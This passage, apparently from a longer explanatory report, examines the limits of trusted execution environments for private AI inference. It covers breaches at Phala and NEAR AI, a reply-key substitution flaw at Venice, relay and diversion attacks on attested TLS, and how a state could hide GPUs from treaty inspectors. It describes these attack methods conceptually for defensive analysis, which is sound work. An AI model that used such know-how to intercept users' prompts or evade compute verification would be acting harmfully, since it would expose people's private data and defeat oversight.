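Newer chips do not solve the problem for small hosts. After the WireTap attack, Phala told its SGX node operators to shut down their nodes and moved to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, but the TEE.fail attack also works on TDX. A small host can do more for its customers by renting machines from a large cloud, because customers can then check who owns the machines.

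### Attested code can still be unsafe

The check M = M* confirms that a machine loaded the expected program, but not that the program is secure or that the provider uses the TEE for every request. Three cases from November 2026 show what can go wrong.

At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, according to Miller. The attack also depended on a break-in at the company's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not cover. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with production traffic passing through software left in bypass mode. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

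A customer could have noticed only if the attestation covered the setting. Gloria Z considers gaps in the measurement perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised the same weakness when it audited Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp. The measurement has to cover every option that affects privacy, or an operator can change one without changing the measurement. A customer who buys through a reseller also has to find out who checks the attestation, if anyone does.

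NEAR AI, another provider, was using its TEE when an attacker got in. The attack combined two flaws:

1. SGLang, the open-source program that runs NEAR AI's models, has a function for updating the weights that can turn incoming data into running code. An administrator password should protect this function, but NEAR AI had never set one.
2. NEAR AI's own proxy, which should have blocked outside requests to such functions, let one through.

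Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code on an inference server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also reached systems outside the TEE and took the account details of about 100 users. According to the report, confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the software inside the TEE.

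Customers could not have detected the attack through attestation, because the chip measures code as it loads, and code injected later does not change the measurement. The hospital's check would have passed during the attack, and the hospital would have sent its prompt.

The third case concerns Venice, a reseller that offers end-to-end encryption to a TEE. The customer encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it, and includes a public key with which the TEE should encrypt the answer. But this key travels outside the encrypted prompt, in a part of the request that Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider or intruder at Venice could replace the customer's key with their own, read the answer, re-encrypt it with the customer's key and pass it on. For a hospital that asks for a summary of a patient's record, this would be almost as bad as exposing the prompt, because the summary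 repeats the most important parts of the record. The security researcher KTibow reported the flaw in November. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed it, including one by Miller. Unlike the other two cases, this is a possible attack that nobody is known to have used.

Defenders of TEEs can point out that attestation and published code helped outsiders find some of these problems. The app developer teemoon reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images. It noted in August that the control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. With an ordinary server, nobody outside the company would have known. But teemoon missed the two steps that made the attack possible, and NEAR AI did not set a password in time despite the warning. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers share, from 2025, and knows of no provider whose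 bug bounty covers that software.

### The same failures with cryptography

Homomorphic encryption would have contained all three failures. MPC would have contained the one at Phala, but the other two only under certain conditions.

| Failure | With homomorphic encryption | With MPC on two servers |
|---|---|---|
| Phala's unprotected server | The intruder copies only ciphertexts | The intruder copies one share |
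| NEAR AI's flaw in SGLang | The intruder copies only ciphertexts | The intruder copies one share, or both if the second server has the same flaw |
| Venice's replaceable reply key | The answer is already encrypted under the hospital's key, so there is no reply key to replace | A reseller that passes on both shares of the answer could use the same trick |

Zero-knowledge proofs would not have kept any of these prompts or answers secret, but they could have exposed an attacker who used NEAR AI's weight-update function to change the model.

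Cryptographic software has bugs too, and some are very similar to those in hardware-based systems. In the Frozen Heart flaw, programmers left a public value out of a hash, which let attackers prove false statements. Venice's format similarly left the reply key out of the encryption. Homomorphic encryption could also be bypassed if a developer deployed a test program that keeps the secret key next to the server's code.

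A TEE needs more of its software to be free of bugs than a homomorphic server does to keep prompts private. A flaw in the homomorphic server's programs could produce a wrong answer, but the server has no decryption key to leak. In a TEE, a flaw in the inference engine, the proxy or the operating system can expose every prompt on the machine.

Homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of 12,000 or more, so it was not a realistic option for Phala or NEAR AI. They could more easily have reduced the code in the TEE and paid people to attack it. Gloria Z recommends an operating system with no remote login, package manager or other features that could change it after it starts. But an inference engine is still a large program, and a smaller operating system would not have removed the flaw in SGLang.

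### A genuine machine in the wrong hands

A client can also verify a sound program on a genuine chip and still send its data to an attacker. TLS (Transport Layer Security) sets up the encryption when a browser connects to a website. During the opening exchange, called the handshake, the server presents a certificate for its name. Attested TLS combines TLS with attestation.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that some attested TLS protocols send the attestation in place of the certificate, so the client learns which program the server runs but not whose server it is. In what they call a diversion attack, someone who controls the network redirects the hospital's connection to another machine that runs the same program in a TEE. The measurement is correct, so the hospital sends its prompt. If the attacker has already broken that machine's TEE,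 the attacker can read the prompt. One compromised machine anywhere could therefore threaten every connection of this kind.

A relay attack does not require a broken TEE. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes one that works against Meta's system, where the attestation contains only a random number that the client sent during the handshake. The attacker's ordinary computer accepts the hospital's connection, forwards the number to a genuine TEE and passes the resulting attestation back. The hospital accepts the attestation, even though the hospital shares its encryption keys with the attacker's computer. Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding this attack.

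Adding the server's public key to the attestation, as in the earlier hospital example, prevents the simple version of the attack. This defense fails if the matching private key exists outside the TEE, for example because an administrator installed it from outside or a software flaw leaked it. A flaw like the one at NEAR AI could therefore let an attacker impersonate the server even after the break-in ended, until the provider replaced the key.

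Sardar states the property that a sound protocol needs. For every attestation e,

client accepts e on a connection with secret x ∧ server issued e for a connection with secret y ⇒ x = y.

An attestation sent during the handshake cannot be tied to the key that encrypts the prompt, because that key depends on all of the server's handshake messages, including a final one it has not yet sent. SC Media reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks.

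The proposed fix is to attest after the handshake. The client and server first set up an ordinary connection, in which the client checks the server's certificate. The server then sends an attestation tied to that connection's keys. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the server, with different keys, so a forwarded attestation does not match the client's connection. Sardar knows of no attacks on this approach.

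So far the fixes are mostly drafts and prototypes. Cocos AI, one of the affected projects, acknowledged the relay attacks and issued a high-severity security advisory. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, formed a working group whose charter requires formal analysis, and there is a draft for attestation after the handshake. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another design, TLSLatch, in which the client's software holds back all data until it has verified an attestation for that connection. Customers still have to ask each provider which protocol it uses.

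Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines that called the core of confidential computing broken. It argues that the researchers broke a way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. This is correct, so providers can fix the flaw without waiting for new chips. Sakurai adds that diversion is a threat only if the connection ends at a machine that someone can physically attack, which a client can rule out by checking who owns the machine.

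Both remedies work well against outsiders but do much less against a dishonest operator, who holds the right certificate and can send customers to a tampered machine on its own list. Diversion is a problem only because a TEE makes the prompt readable at its destination. Homomorphic encryption keeps the prompt equally secret whichever server receives it, and a zero-knowledge proof is just as convincing no matter who sends it.

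### When the operator is a rival state

Suppose states A and B agree not to develop dangerous AI models, and A's inspectors want to know what B's data centres are running. B controls the buildings, the staff and the software, and possibly the chip maker as well. The TEE's guarantee requires, among other things, that the vendor is honest and that nobody has tampered with the board. A would therefore have to trust B about the board, and possibly about the vendor too. Gloria Z considers extracting keys with an interposer one of the easier attacks in this situation.

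Gloria Z nevertheless makes a serious case for TEEs. Inspectors could check an attestation, as a customer does, and learn which program handles the prompts without reading any of them. The program could enforce the treaty's rules by passing every request through a safety filter and logging how much computation it used. Without such a method, enforcing a treaty might require mass surveillance of what people ask AI systems. Companies also have their own reason to build the technology, since customers want private AI services. Apple, Google, Meta and Tinfoil have already published designs that inspectors could build on.

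Gloria Z's concern about auditability limits this argument, because inspectors from A cannot confirm that B's chips do what their designs specify. Gloria Z believes open chip designs could solve part of the problem with enough effort, but sees no settled solution to the vendors' control of the keys. Commercial demand may not help much because, as Gloria Z concedes, a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile state.

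Even a perfect TEE would leave a gap, because an attestation covers one virtual machine and not the whole data centre. B could start a second virtual machine that ignores the treaty, and the first would have no way of detecting it. If B has n GPUs that each perform s operations per second and hides a share h of them, it reaches a total of T operations after

t = T / (h × n × s).

Gloria Z assumes 10,000 GPUs, each running 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a hidden share of 1%. The hidden computation would then reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's proposed treaty in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. For this to take ten years, the inspectors would have to account for all but about three of the GPUs.

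Zero-knowledge proofs could show A that a declared answer came from a declared model, without any trust in B's chips, but they too cannot show that B ran nothing else. Replacing trust in hardware with cryptography would therefore solve only part of the treaty's problem.

Inspectors would need evidence from outside the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that attestations from a data centre under the adversary's control are probably not enough on their own against a state. The participants discussed power sensors, tamper-detecting enclosures, and rerunning randomly chosen requests to check the declared results. Sensor measurements are coarse and might miss a hidden share of 1%, but B would have to fool the sensors and the attestations at the same time. A TEE could add useful detail about declared work in such a system,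 but if it were the only evidence, A would have to trust B about the things the treaty is supposed to verify.

### What customers think they are buying

Critics' last objection is that companies use the same words for both kinds of protection. Companies describe both as encryption, although a TEE decrypts the prompt on the operator's machine and a homomorphic server never holds the key. "Proof" is similarly ambiguous. Phala's *Private Inference*, a product page, offers attestation reports and signed receipts under the heading "Unified proof". Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation convinces only someone who trusts the vendor and the people with physical access to the machine.

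According to Wombatech, none of the chip makers display their exclusions prominently, and many companies that use TEEs make public claims that are wrong, misleading or unclear. Moore, who later published the Dragos study, said customers find it hard to know what they are getting. In its response to WireTap, Phala wrote that trust collapses once someone extracts the attestation keys, but it also told users that their transactions were still protected and that they didn't need to do anything.

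A misleading label can do harm even if the product is better than an ordinary server. Suppose a summary is worth v to the hospital, a leak would cost h, and the true chance of a leak is r. Sending the record makes sense if v > rh. If the label leads the hospital to believe in a smaller chance r′, it also sends records for which

r′h < v < rh,

and each of these is a mistake. As an illustration, let h be $10,000, r 0.5% and r′ 0.01%. The hospital then sends any record whose summary is worth more than $1, although it should send only those worth more than $50. The evidence that customers behave this way is indirect. Hospitals and banks have held back their most sensitive data, and providers market private inference partly to change their minds.

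The usual reply is that partial protection is better than none. The critic behind the blog Unmitigated Risk writes that confidential computing has a growing record of vulnerabilities and an attestation infrastructure that does not work at scale. The critic still believes in the technology, and praises Signal's private contact discovery and Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple publishes every production version of the Private Cloud Compute server software in a public log, and its devices connect only to servers whose measurements match the log.

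The Dragos study supports this reply, because ordinary services have misleading labels too. "Zero data retention" is supposed to mean that a provider does not store prompts. According to The Hacker News, some test requests to an unnamed Chinese AI lab's models carried this label or one forbidding data collection, and the lab opened the secret links from about two-thirds of them. The labels were only promises, whereas a customer can at least check an attestation.

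But the reply defends the use of TEEs, not the way companies advertise them. A provider could offer the same protection while telling the hospital that remote administrators cannot read its prompts as long as the software is sound, but that someone who tampers with the server might be able to. The hospital could then send only the records for which that protection is enough.
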